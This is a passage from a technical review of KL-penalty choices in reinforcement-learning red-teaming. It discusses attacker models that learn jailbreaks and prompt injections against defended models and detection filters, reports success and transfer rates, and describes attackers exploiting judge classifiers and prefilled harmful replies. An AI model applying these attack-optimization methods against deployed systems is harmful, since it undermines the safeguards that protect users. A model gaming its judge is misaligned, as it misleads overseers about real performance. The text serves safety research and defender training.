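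At the other end, accepting less success soon stops increasing variety. When the toxicity weight falls from 0.4 to 0.3, success drops by 25 points, but both variety scores hardly change. DiveR-CT shows the same pattern between thresholds of 0.7 and 0.5.

Zhao and colleagues kept the KL coefficient at 0.001 throughout, but its effect changed because it depends on the coefficient's size relative to the toxicity weight. Lowering that weight from 1 to 0.4 and then 0.3 has the same effect on the optimum as keeping it at 1, raising β from 0.001 to 0.0025 and then 0.0033, and scaling up every other term in proportion, including novelty, entropy and the gibberish penalty. The novelty rewards are the largest of these terms, so they probably account for most of the change. In DiveR-CT, the multiplier rises and falls during training, and the effective KL coefficient changes with it.

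The threshold applies to the average score, so whenever the multiplier is above zero, an attack scored 0.96 still receives more reward than one scored 0.83. Treating all successful prompts alike would require a cutoff for each prompt, such as the adjustment by GX-Chen and colleagues that makes all texts above a chosen reward equally likely.

DiveR-CT also changes the reward for novelty in meaning. Hong and colleagues compare a new prompt with the average of all past prompts. After 100,000 prompts, one more hardly changes that average, so an attacker can find an unusual subject and keep using it. DiveR-CT compares each prompt with its 16 nearest neighbours in the history, so a prompt no longer counts as novel once the history contains 16 copies of it.

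To separate the effects of the two changes, Zhao and colleagues added only the nearest-neighbour reward to the earlier method. At a success rate of about 48%, this produced between a third and two-thirds of DiveR-CT's gain in variety, depending on the measure. The rest presumably comes from the thresholds for toxicity and gibberish, though some of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

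A threshold also makes the success rate more predictable. Success rates in the table are within about three points of the chosen value, while a fixed weight gives different results against different defenders. When Zhao and colleagues switched to Llama 2-chat and Llama 3, the earlier method's success rate fell sharply at its default weight. DiveR-CT kept a higher rate and more variety. Thresholds also seem to reduce exploitation of the judge. When the researchers rescored every prompt with a second classifier, the attacker trained without novelty rewards lost much of its apparent success. For all methods, the drop was larger when the attacker had aimed for a higher score.

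### Sampling from the tilted policy

Instead of adding rewards for variety, Lee and colleagues try to reach the tilted policy that ordinary training misses. Their attacker is a generative flow network (GFlowNet), trained with the squared-difference method that Yun and colleagues also examined. It should write each prompt x with a probability proportional to

exp( average log-probability that the reply is toxic / β ) · π_ref(x)^(1/γ)

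With γ = 1, their usual setting, this is the tilted policy for a reward equal to the logarithm of the toxicity probability. Larger values of γ make the policy favour likely text less strongly without making it less sensitive to toxicity. Hong and colleagues' entropy bonus has a related effect and corresponds to γ = 11.

Unlike REINFORCE, this training takes about half of its prompts from a store of earlier prompts and the rest from the current attacker, often at a randomly chosen temperature. An attack the current policy has nearly stopped generating can therefore still influence the next update. But Lee and colleagues' comparison changes the reward as well as the training method, since they used the logarithm of the toxicity probability here and the probability itself for REINFORCE.

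β ranged from 0.01 to 1 in the experiments. The logarithm in the reward makes the optimal policy very sensitive to β. For example, two prompts might be equally likely under the reference model, but one has a 90% chance of a toxic reply and the other 50%. If the classifier gives every reply to a given prompt the same score, the optimal policy makes the first prompt 1.8 times as likely as the second at β = 1, 357 times at β = 0.1 and more than 10²⁵ times at β = 0.01. Each setting tested gave either many toxic replies from similar prompts or varied prompts that seldom drew toxic replies.

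Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They collected every prompt from training with a toxicity score above 0.7 and a reference log-probability above −100, then fine-tuned the original attacker on all of them without a KL penalty. The results depended little on the β used to collect the prompts, because each collected prompt had equal weight, whether it scored 0.71 or 0.99.

Most of the final performance comes from the additional fine-tuning. Against Gemma-2b-it, the GFlowNet attacker succeeded 12% of the time without it and 85% with it. The first stage still matters for exploration. Against Llama 2-chat, Hong and colleagues' method found no prompts that passed the filter, while the GFlowNet found 9,021.

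Variety also helped the attacks transfer. Lee and colleagues tested the attackers trained on Gemma-2b-it against ten other models. The REINFORCE attacker's single prompt worked 91% of the time on one model and never on the other nine. The two-stage attacker succeeded against all ten, 23% to 77% of the time depending on the model. Another attacker, trained on Llama 2-chat, succeeded against GPT-4o 65% of the time.

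A defender also learns little from one prompt. After safety training on prompts from the REINFORCE attacker, Gemma-2b-it still gave toxic replies to 81% of the two-stage attacker's prompts, down from 85%. After training on the two-stage attacker's prompts, it gave toxic replies to under 4%. That test favours the two-stage method, since the same attacker supplied both the training and test prompts. But the two-stage method also did better on prompts written by an untrained model from a few examples, where the toxic reply rate was 2%, compared with 17% after training on the REINFORCE attacker's prompts.

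These success rates depend on the judge. When Lee and colleagues used a hate-speech classifier to train an attacker against Llama 2-chat, the classifier scored four refusals printed in their paper between 0.72 and 0.96 for toxicity. Llama Guard, a model built to judge the safety of conversations, scored the same refusals at 0.02 or below. The researchers also saw this problem with REINFORCE and with Hong and colleagues' method, and switched to Llama Guard for defenders with safety training.

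The two-stage method can only spread probability over attacks that the first stage finds, and those tend to be the easy ones. Active Attacks (Yun et al.) counters this by retraining the defender, so the attacker stops earning reward for prompts the defender has learned to refuse. Like a novelty reward, this makes old successes less valuable, but an attack loses value because the defender now resists it. The method changes the reward and leaves the KL penalty in place, so a gain over earlier attackers would again be little evidence about the right coefficient.

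### Readability at different coefficients

None of the three sweeps of β includes a readability score for each setting. Perez and colleagues print sample questions instead. Hong and colleagues ran their sweep on film reviews, without a gibberish penalty, and plot only toxicity and variety. Lee and colleagues plot the same two measures for the GFlowNet. They expect a much smaller β to lead the attacker to unlikely text that exploits errors in the classifier. This agrees with the theory, but their sweep does not test it.

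The missing scores make variety harder to interpret, because Self-BLEU, like the novelty rewards, counts nonsense as varied. Zhao and colleagues print several prompts in which the method with novelty rewards runs ordinary words together into invented compounds. Each compound probably counts as a new word, which earns a novelty reward without adding an idea. These prompts appeared even though the objective included a gibberish penalty.

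A score based on the reference's log-probability has the opposite bias, towards short and familiar requests. Lee and colleagues give three grammatical prompts with nearly the same toxicity. The ten-word prompt has a log-probability of −26, and one about twice as long has −83. With γ = 1, the target distribution makes the shorter one e⁵⁷ (about 6 × 10²⁴) times as likely. There are vastly more long prompts than short ones, which partly offsets this bias.

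The second stage's −100 limit also applies to the sum over tokens, so it accepts nine tokens of noise at 10 nats per token but rejects a well-written 50-token scenario at 2.5 nats per token.

A sweep that tested all three properties would need a readability check that wasn't used in training, such as human ratings. Researchers could discard the prompts that fail it and measure success and variety among the rest. They would also need to report the KL divergence each attacker reached, since the same β can leave two attackers at very different distances from the reference model.

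## Choosing the attacker's reference, or removing the penalty

Most of the attackers described so far used a frozen copy of their own starting model as the reference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists the instruction-tuned model as the most common choice and earlier reinforcement learning checkpoints as an alternative. Instruction-tuned models usually refuse harmful requests, which makes them awkward references for an attacker, so some researchers have removed the KL penalty entirely.

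### What each reference makes costly

A reference suits an attacker if many of the reference's prompts succeed. Let q be the share that do. An attacker that always succeeds has a KL divergence of at least log(1/q) from that reference. It reaches this minimum by writing only the reference's successful prompts, in their original proportions. The table applies this bound to four references with invented success rates.

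| Reference | Share of outputs that attempt the attack | Success rate of those attempts | Minimum KL for constant success | Penalty at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model that usually refuses | 1% | 10% | 6.9 nats | 0.69 |
| Pretrained model | 25% | 10% | 3.7 nats | 0.37 |
| Instruction-tuned model with refusals removed | 100% | 10% | 2.3 nats | 0.23 |
| Attacker fine-tuned on example attacks | 100% | 30% | 1.2 nats | 0.12 |

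For the model that usually refuses, 4.6 of the 6.9 nats come from overcoming refusals. A pretrained model has no safety training to undo, but it has only learned to continue text, so it may ignore the attacker's instructions.

Removing a model's refusals does not make it a good attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested several "uncensored" models as attackers. In single-turn attacks on GPT-4.1, an uncensored Qwen2.5-14B succeeded on 22.5% of harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard benchmark. The ordinary version succeeded on 23.3%, and the version they trained with reinforcement learning succeeded on 79.1%. With an uncensored model as the reference, the attacker would incur no penalty for moving away from refusals, but it would still have most of its learning to do.

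A reference that refuses may also be less of an obstacle than the table suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a Qwen3.5-9B attacker that stopped self-censoring after about ten steps, despite a KL coefficient of 0.1. They also rewarded reasoning that committed to the task, which probably helped. Their penalty was the usual one in GRPO, which only weakly resists text that has become more likely than under the reference, so a correctly computed penalty might have slowed the attacker more.

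### Starting from example attacks

Perez and colleagues made their reference from an attacker fine-tuned on questions that had already worked. More recently, *Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used a similar supervised warm start, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,000 example attacks as the first of three training stages.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning without the defender. The attacker earns reward for keeping to its assigned objective and for writing prompts that differ from others in the same group, and the KL coefficient is 0.01. In the third stage, the reward also requires a harmful reply from the defender, and the coefficient rises to 0.04. Successes against the intact defender would be rare at first, so the attacker trains against three weakened copies, from weakest to strongest.

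Guo and colleagues also trained a version without the supervised stage. Averaged over eight defenders, it succeeded on 56% of HarmBench requests, compared with about 65% for the full version. Its prompts were also less varied, with an average diversity score of 0.86 compared with 0.98. They conclude that without prior knowledge of attacks, reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few that work.

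This comparison does not isolate the effect of the reference, because supervised training also changes where the attacker starts. The formulas in *Jailbreak-R1* use one symbol for both the reference and the policy that samples the prompts, so it is unclear whether the reference changes between stages. If the reference is a fresh copy of the attacker at the start of each stage, the penalty in the third stage measures distance from a model already trained to write attacks. If the reference is still the original Qwen model, the attacker starts that stage already penalized for what it learned in earlier stages.

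Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their multi-turn attackers starting from single-turn attackers, so the same question arises. Switching off the add-on weights makes the original assistant the reference, unless the team first merged the single-turn attacker's add-on weights into the model, in which case the single-turn attacker is the reference.

### Resetting the reference during training

Developers can also update the reference as the attacker learns. The main evidence comes from reasoning tasks such as mathematics. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL term can dominate the loss in long runs, leaving only small updates. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that training stalls after a few hundred steps. The remedy in *Scaling Up RL* is to periodically replace the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy and restart the optimiser, the part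 of the program that turns gradients into weight changes.

If each phase between resets ran to its optimum, the result would be easy to calculate. The first phase multiplies each text's probability under the reference by exp(R/β), and the next phase multiplies the result by exp(R/β) again. After k phases, the policy is

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( k · R(y) / β )

This is the tilted policy for the original reference with a coefficient of β/k. In the earlier example with three prompts, an attacker with β = 0.1 would write the fluent reframing almost every time after two phases. Its output would be 5% gibberish after five phases and nearly all gibberish after ten. Each phase begins with a penalty of zero, so the measured KL could stay modest throughout.

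Training in practice doesn't reach these optima, and resets may have benefits the formula leaves out. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that resets improved models trained to summarise Reddit posts. They attribute the improvement to resets leading training toward flatter regions, where small changes to the weights barely alter the reward. The reward model was more accurate in those regions.

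For an attacker, a reset also carries any flaws it has learned into the new reference. If most of its prompts share one theme by then, the penalty will discourage it from moving away from that theme. Developers would benefit from checking a snapshot for readability and variety before using it as the reference.

### The argument for keeping only entropy

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) drops the reference altogether. Its attacker writes prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document or web page that a model reads while working for a user. An attack succeeds if the model follows the hidden instruction. The defenders include models and filters built to resist such attacks.

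They start by splitting KL divergence into entropy and cross-entropy. They want to keep the entropy part, because an attacker that writes a wider range of prompts is more likely to find a rare one that gets past the defence. The cross-entropy part pulls the attacker toward a general-purpose model, which in their view provides no information about effective attacks. They accept that this pull is useful for an assistant, whose reference behaves well, but argue that it only hinders an attacker, which has to move far from its starting point to succeed. They therefore replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus.

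The claim about the reference is too strong as a general rule. In experiments by Bullwinkel and colleagues, an untrained Qwen2.5-14B attacker succeeded on 23% of AdvBench requests in one turn and 59% over several turns. In *PISmith*, the attacker's instructions outline a general approach, and the reference in a KL penalty would receive the same instructions. The claim is more plausible for hardened defenders, which block nearly everything an untrained attacker writes.

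A well-trained policy can become a good attacker even when its reference is a very poor one and it has to move far from it. If success earns 1 and failure 0, the tilted policy succeeds at least half the time as long as the reference's success rate is above roughly e^(−1/β). That threshold is one success in 22,000 attempts at β = 0.1, and one in 72 billion at the 0.04 used in the last stage of *Jailbreak-R1*.

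But the attacker may never find the successes during training. *PISmith*'s attacker makes 15,000 attempts when training on question answering. If one in a million succeeded, the chance of seeing any success would be about 1.5%. The KL penalty has no effect at the start, because the attacker is still identical to its reference and the penalty's gradient is zero. Once the attacker has moved away from the reference, though, a group in which every attempt fails provides no training signal except the penalty's pull back toward it. An entropy bonus instead uses such groups to widen the search, which is the best reason to prefer it when successes are rare.

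Yet for prompts of a fixed length, an entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a model that picks every token uniformly at random, because the attacker's divergence from that model is a constant minus the attacker's entropy. Yin and colleagues have in effect replaced an English-writing reference model with this random one. In the three-prompt example, replacing a KL penalty of weight 0.1 with an entropy bonus of the same weight would raise the share of gibberish from almost nothing to 98%.

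### A bonus with a cap

Yin and colleagues limit this danger by applying the entropy bonus only while entropy is below 0.5. If they measure entropy in nats per token, this cap equals the entropy of an even choice among about 1.6 tokens. They explain that when successes are rare, the reward gives only weak gradients, so an uncapped bonus would dominate training. Each token would become more random until the prompts became incoherent and stopped working.

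The weight of the bonus also depends on r̄, the average reward in the current step, which here is the share of attempts that succeed:

weight = 0.001 + 0.009 · (0.5 − r̄) / 0.5 when r̄ is below 0.5, and 0.001 otherwise

The weight is 0.01 when no attack succeeds, 0.0055 at a success rate of 25%, and 0.001 at 50% or above. The attacker therefore searches widely at first and later concentrates on what works. Yin and colleagues say the weight can vary this much because an attacker, unlike an assistant, does not need to preserve its general abilities.

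They also give rare successes more weight. When one attempt in a group of 15 succeeds, standard GRPO gives it an advantage of about 3.7 and each failure about −0.27. Their method multiplies the success's advantage by 4.5, to about 16.7, and leaves the failures unchanged. The multiplier can reach 5, and it falls to 1 when half of the group succeeds.

Reaching the cap stops the bonus but does not bring entropy back down, whereas a KL penalty toward a fluent model would tend to lower it. The bonus that made Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker incoherent also had a cap, of 2.0, though its maximum weight was fifteen times as large and it applied only to the first five tokens of each prompt. Their attacker was still trained with a KL penalty, so a KL term does not guarantee readable text when the bonus is too strong.

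### Whether the experiment isolates the KL penalty

Yin and colleagues tested the parts of their method against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. The table's last column gives the average success rate of a single attempt over 13 benchmarks.

| Version | KL penalty | Entropy bonus | Extra weight on rare successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | Yes | No | No | 0.05 |
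| Without the entropy bonus | No | No | Yes | 0.09 |
| Without the extra weight | No | Yes | No | 0.57 |
| Full method | No | Yes | Yes | 0.87 |

The second row is based on the assumption that this version is the full method with only the bonus removed. The full loss has no KL term, so nothing would then keep the attacker near a reference.

No two rows differ only in the KL penalty. The version without the extra weight both removes the penalty from standard GRPO and adds the bonus. The hyperparameter list also omits the KL coefficient for the standard attacker, so readers cannot tell whether the penalty was strong or negligible. A direct test would add a KL penalty to the full method at several coefficients, or remove it from standard GRPO and change nothing else.

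The results still suggest that removing the penalty does little by itself. The version without the bonus reaches only 0.09, even with extra weight on its successes. The bonus accounts for most of the improvement, and developers can add it without removing the KL term.

Yin and colleagues also report that the standard attacker's entropy collapsed as it overfitted to the few prompts that had worked. Such an attacker has probably moved far from its reference, so its penalty was too weak to keep its prompts varied. This is some evidence against the idea that the reference was restricting the attacker.

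How hard the defender is to attack seems to matter more. On InjecAgent, which tests models that use external tools, the standard attacker succeeded 61% of the time against GPT-4.1-nano but only 6% against Meta-SecAlign-8B. The full method succeeded at least 99% of the time against both. Ordinary KL-penalised training can therefore work reasonably well when early successes are common enough to learn from.

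In research on reasoning, by contrast, *Scaling Up RL* found that a KL penalty prevented entropy collapse more reliably than adjusting the sampling temperature or using DAPO, a modified form of GRPO. It adds that arguments for removing the penalty often concern base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. A model with that training has useful behaviour to preserve. This reasoning applies well to a warm-started attacker, but less well to one whose fine-tuning mostly taught it to refuse.

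RL-Hammer, an earlier prompt-injection method, also removes the penalty, though it is not a cleaner test of doing so. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, developed it to test defences such as SecAlign more thoroughly. Promptfoo, a company that makes security testing tools for AI applications, lists removing the KL penalty among RL-Hammer's techniques for coping with rare rewards, and describes the attacker as trained from scratch, without warm-up data. Such an attacker has no example attacks for a reference to preserve, which may be why its designers saw little use for the penalty.

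RL-Hammer also trains against both a defended and an undefended model, so that some attempts succeed from the beginning. It therefore changes how often the attacker is rewarded as well as the penalty. In the comparison by Yin and colleagues, RL-Hammer averaged 0.48 per attempt against Meta-SecAlign-8B, well above standard GRPO but well below *PISmith*, at 0.87. If their version of RL-Hammer also omitted the KL term, something other than that term must explain the gap between RL-Hammer and *PISmith*.

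### What the attacker is for

An attacker used to measure the worst an adversary could do has less need for a natural-sounding reference. Hidden instructions on a web page, for example, only have to get past whatever filter is in place and work on the model that reads them. *PISmith* succeeded on 82%, 89% and 52% of single attempts against a small Qwen model protected by each of three detection filters in turn.

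Even here, some restraint can be useful if the attacker could learn to fool its judge. Ackermann and colleagues note that recent projects have dropped the KL penalty when rewards are based on fixed rules, but warn that without it a model may exploit a reward that comes from a learned model or a language model acting as judge. In one of their runs, a small model learned to fool the judge of its mathematics answers, and its true performance collapsed. Many attackers get their reward from similar judges. AgentDojo, another benchmark for models that use tools, avoids the problem by checking whether the action the attacker wanted took place. *PISmith* succeeded there on 24% to 64% of single attempts, depending on the model, so its results are not due only to a lenient judge.

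Ackermann and colleagues propose another replacement for KL, a penalty on the size of the reward's gradient. It steers training toward flat regions without tying the policy to a reference. It prevented exploitation of the judge in their mathematics experiments, but they acknowledge that their theory doesn't rule out flat regions where the reward is wrong. The penalty also wouldn't directly favour readable prompts.

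Attacks meant for training a defender also need to be readable and varied. Yin and colleagues suggest using their attacker for such training too, but they evaluate it by attack success and the defended model's remaining usefulness, not by the readability or variety of its prompts. A warm-started reference seems better for this purpose, provided the example attacks are varied and readable.

An entropy bonus alone may not provide the variety such training needs. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared attackers trained with and without their version of the bonus, at a maximum weight of 0.1. The bonus made wording less repetitive, lowering Self-BLEU from 0.42 to 0.30, and slightly increased the variety of meaning. But the success rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 83.9% to 73.4%, and the attackers still used a few familiar framings. Another method, which adjusts individual tokens' updates to keep entropy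 steady, barely changed success or variety. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies directly instead.

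## The defender's penalty: robustness against capability loss

The defender's reference model is a working assistant that responds well to ordinary requests but badly to some attacks, and the KL penalty discourages changes to both kinds of response. A large coefficient therefore preserves some of the harmful behaviour that training should remove, but useful abilities may decline if the coefficient is too small.

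### How much harm the penalty preserves

Suppose the reference answers an attack prompt either with a harmful reply, which earns −1, or with a refusal, which earns +1. The tilted policy multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(R/β). Dividing the probability of harm by the probability of refusal gives the odds of harm:

h / (1 − h) = [ h_ref / (1 − h_ref) ] · exp(−2/β)

Here h_ref is the share of harmful replies under the reference and h is the share under the tilted policy. If 90% of the reference's replies are harmful, its odds of harm are 9 to 1. At β = 1, the exponential is 0.135, so the odds fall to about 1.2 to 1 and 55% of replies are still harmful. The table gives the results for other values of β and for a reference that is harmful 1% of the time.

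| β | Harmful replies, reference at 90% | Harmful replies, reference at 1% | KL for the 90% case (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 0.4% | 0.07 |
| 1 | 55% | 0.1% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 0.02% | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.04% | under 1 in a million | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 2 in 100 million | 2 in 100 billion | 2.3 |

The harm disappears at fairly moderate coefficients because removing it requires little KL divergence from the reference model. If the reference already refuses 10% of the time, always refusing takes only log(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats.

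For other rewards, the gap between a refusal and a harmful reply replaces the 2 in the formula. Solving for β gives the largest coefficient that meets a given safety target:

β = (reward gap) / log( reference odds / target odds )

With a gap of 2, reducing the probability of a harmful reply from 90% to 1% requires a β of 0.29 or less, and reducing it to one in a million requires 0.125 or less. The right target depends on how many times an adversary can try. At β = 0.5, five attempts at the same prompt produce at least one harmful reply 53% of the time. A thousand attempts do so 34% of the time at β = 0.2 and about 0.002% of the time at β = 0.1.

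The same formula applies to harmless requests that the reference sometimes refuses. If an answer earns more than a refusal, a smaller β also reduces needless refusals. But the calculation assumes that the judge is right, that training reaches the optimum, and that the model can change its behaviour on one prompt without affecting any other. The last assumption is the least realistic, and most of the capability loss occurs because it is false.

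The objective also provides little incentive to remove harm that has become rare. If the remaining harm has probability h, removing it from a tilted policy lowers the penalised reward by β · log[1/(1 − h)]. That is 0.8 at β = 1, a large loss on a reward scale from −1 to 1, but only 0.00008 at β = 0.2. A developer who wants even fewer failures at the lower coefficient would therefore lose almost no penalised reward, but would have difficulty finding the failures to train on.

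### Failures too rare to sample

In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) state that ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average reward, while methods that concentrate on the worst outputs usually lower average performance. They trace part of the problem to sampling. Training directly lowers the probability of a bad reply only when the model writes it, so the model receives fewer corrections as it improves, even though a one-in-a-million failure still matters when it answers queries from a billion users.

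A KL penalty can reduce a defender's robustness when harmful replies are rare. If a defender gives a harmful reply 1% of the time and GRPO samples eight replies to each prompt, about 92% of the groups contain no harmful reply. When the judge gives all eight replies the same score, the reward contributes no gradient, and only the penalty updates the defender, pulling it back toward the reference model.

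RePULSe trains a second model to write bad replies. Its target is a tilted policy with the sign of the reward reversed and the current model in place of a frozen reference. This target therefore concentrates on replies that score badly and that the current model might still write. The second model is trained with forward KL to encourage it to cover many kinds of failure instead of settling on one. Each update to the main model combines ordinary reinforcement learning with a term that lowers its probability of writing the bad replies.

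The first test of RePULSe used a problem small enough to calculate exactly, in which DistilGPT2, a small language model, continued one prompt with two tokens. Standard methods quickly reduced the probability of words on a list of offensive terms but then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it, with nearly the same average reward. These runs had no KL penalty, so a defender can stall short of complete safety even without one.

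The larger experiments did include the penalty, with a coefficient β of 0.2 for a 135-million-parameter model and 2 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Rewards ranged from about −7 to 7 for the smaller model and −10 to 10 for the larger, so these penalties are weaker than the coefficients suggest. If a bad reply scores 10 points below the alternative, the tilted policy divides the bad reply's odds by about 150 at β = 2 and by e⁵⁰ at β = 0.2. The penalty could therefore have limited safety in the Llama runs, but hardly in the runs with the smaller model.

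In both settings, RePULSe achieved a better tradeoff between penalised reward and the frequency of bad outputs than standard training, although it made half as many updates to the main model. The models it trained also seemed more resistant to an automated search for adversarial suffixes, but that test used only ten prompts.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues chose high penalty coefficients so that training would come close to its optimum with limited computing power. When they lowered the coefficients, training took longer to converge, and RePULSe trained for two passes over the data did much worse than standard methods trained for four. A lower coefficient allows a safer optimum but may require more training to reach it. They don't report a sweep over coefficients that would show how much of the remaining harm came from the penalty.

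### What Self-RedTeam's defender gained and lost

Liu and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of a defender's abilities before and after adversarial training, using their self-play system, Self-RedTeam. They started from five assistants in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, one with its refusals removed, and took 26,000 requests from the WildJailbreak dataset. Half were harmful, and half were harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The attacker rewrote half of each kind, and the defender received the rest unchanged.

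WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier, labeled whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal. The defender gained r_harm for a harmless reply and lost r_harm for a harmful one. It also gained r_refusal for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and lost r_refusal for answering a harmful prompt or refusing a harmless one. A harmful answer to a harmful prompt therefore earned 2 · (r_harm + r_refusal) less than a refusal, and refusing a harmless prompt earned 2 · r_refusal less than giving a harmless answer.

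In most versions, the model also had to write private reasoning before its reply and received a further reward for using the right format. The KL coefficient was 0.01 throughout. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Attack success is the share of held-out adversarial WildJailbreak prompts that drew a harmful reply. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers the model's answers to GPT-4o's, with a correction for length. IFEval checks whether replies follow instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

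| Version | Attack success | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.2% | 36.91 | 80.4% | 78.9% |
| Defender trained alone | 51.4% | 22.51 | 68.5% | 78.9% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 20.99 | 69.1% | 78.9% |
| Self-play without hidden reasoning | 30.8% | 37.73 | 79.9% | 78.8% |
| Defender trained alone, with supervised data | 50.5% | 35.50 | 74.6% | 78.9% |
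| Self-play with supervised data | 37.2% | 38.09 | 74.3% | 78.9% |

Self-play cut attack success by almost two thirds, but the model's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 36.91 to 20.99. The model still answered 97.1% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in XSTest, slightly more than before training, so it had not simply begun to refuse everything. Its knowledge scores also stayed the same. After training, the model writes worse and follows instructions less well, which a multiple-choice test is unlikely to detect.

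Learning against a live attacker did not cause this damage, since a defender trained alone on fixed prompts lost almost as much. The difference between their win rates, 22.51 and 20.99, is too small to interpret. In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues report a self-play win rate of 14.93 for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 20.73 in their main results for that model.

The safety gains also held against attacks that adapt to the defender, though less evenly. For the 14B version with supervised data, training reduced the success rate of PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt in response to the model's answers, from 21.8% to 10.8%. It reduced the success rate of X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns, only from 76% to 66%.

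### What a coefficient of 0.01 explains

With a reward gap of 2 and β = 0.01, the formula for residual harm multiplies the odds of a harmful reply by exp(−200), so the penalty puts practically no limit on safety at the optimum. If the penalty alone explained why attack success fell only from 74.2% to 27.2%, β would have to be about 1. Liu and colleagues also report that by the end of training, the defender replied harmlessly to nearly 100% of the training attacks. The remaining harm is therefore mostly a failure to generalise from those attacks to the unfamiliar ones in the test.

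The penalty also failed to prevent the capability loss, but this does not show that β = 0.01 caused it. Self-play without hidden reasoning used the same coefficient and made the 14B model almost as safe without lowering its win rate. The loss on this model therefore seems to have come mostly from training it to reason in a new format, and less from the safety reward.

Removing the reasoning may have helped so much because it gave the penalty a better reference. During training, the defender and its reference both receive an instruction to reason before answering. The reference assistant was not built to write this way, so its answers may be worse than usual. The penalty would then keep the defender close to those answers rather than to the assistant's usual ones. Liu and colleagues do not test this explanation.

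Removing hidden reasoning is not a general solution. Without it, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's AlpacaEval win rate fell only slightly, from 24.7 before training to 23.3, but the model went from answering 98.4% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests that look like attacks to answering 52.8%. With hidden reasoning, it answered 85.2% of those requests, but its win rate fell to 17.7.

A coefficient of 0.01 did not prevent the capability loss, but a larger one might have preserved more capability. According to the formula, raising β from 0.01 to 0.2 would still allow a defender whose reference model is harmful 90% of the time to reduce that rate to 0.04%. Liu and colleagues mention that 0.01 worked without adjustment when they moved from Llama to Qwen, but they report no runs at other coefficients, so it is unclear whether any value would have prevented the loss.

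When the attacker and defender share one model, the KL coefficient is harder to raise, because a larger coefficient would also hold the attacker closer to a reference model that refuses to write attacks. Even at β = 0.01, the attacker built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 25% of the requests to write an attack, while those built from Qwen models refused about 0.1%. Separate models can have separate coefficients. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, use 0.1 for the attacker and 0.05 for the defender.

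### Abilities that the training prompts do not exercise

The defender's penalty is an average over training prompts:

penalty = β · average over x in D of KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

where D is the set of prompts in the training run. In Self-RedTeam, half the prompts in D are harmless, but all of these imitate harmful requests. The penalty protects other abilities, such as writing poems or filling in tables, only indirectly, through the weights they share with the replies it does measure.

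The value of this indirect protection depends on whether KL on the training task predicts capability loss on other tasks. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that models with a higher KL from their starting point, measured on the new task, forgot more of what they could do before, whether they were trained by reinforcement learning or on supervised examples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an R² of 0.96 for this relationship, meaning that KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. If the relationship held for defenders, developers could estimate capability loss by measuring KL on attack prompts alone.

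*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a much weaker relationship. Across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL and the drop in performance on other tasks was 0.52, so KL accounted for about 27% of the variation. Some models with a larger KL had forgotten less. The paper also notes that the evidence for the stronger relationship came mostly from synthetic tasks. Its own KL estimates used only 100 examples, and noise in them could have hidden part of the relationship. Even so, a defender's developers would be unwise to rely on KL instead of testing the abilities they care about.

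Both papers measured forward KL, but the usual penalty is reverse KL, which can stay low even when a model stops producing many of the outputs its reference model produces. A low penalty during training is therefore weak evidence that the defender's forward KL is also low.

The papers do agree that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training on the new task. *RL's Razor* attributes this to a tendency to find solutions close to the starting model. For a defender, the closest safe solution is the reference model with its harmful replies removed, which is 2.3 nats from the reference in the earlier example. Reinforcement learning may lead to a similar solution even with a very small β, because it reinforces safe replies that the model already writes. The explicit penalty would then be less important, although the losses in Self-RedTeam show that this tendency does not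 always prevent capability loss.

#### Where in a reply the penalty falls

Most of the KL from learning to refuse falls on a reply's opening words. Suppose the reference model refuses a prompt 10% of the time, and the first five words always show whether a reply is a refusal. A defender that learns to refuse every time can do so with a KL of 2.3 nats (ln 10), all of it on those five words, and then continue exactly as the reference would.

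Gradual changes in style are spread over more tokens. If a defender's answers to harmless requests diverge from the reference by 0.02 nats per token, a 500-token answer accumulates 10 nats. At β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.1, compared with 0.023 for learning to refuse the attack. A penalty summed over the whole reply therefore discourages a gradual decline in writing more than it discourages refusing, as long as the decline appears on the training prompts.

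The concentration on opening words leaves another weakness. Some interfaces let users supply the first words of the model's reply, so an adversary can start a harmful answer for the model to finish. Suppose the reference finishes 99% of the harmful answers started this way. The tilted policy would still recover, because it multiplies the odds of harm by exp(−2/β) at every point in the reply. At β = 0.1, it would finish the harmful answer about twice in ten million attempts.

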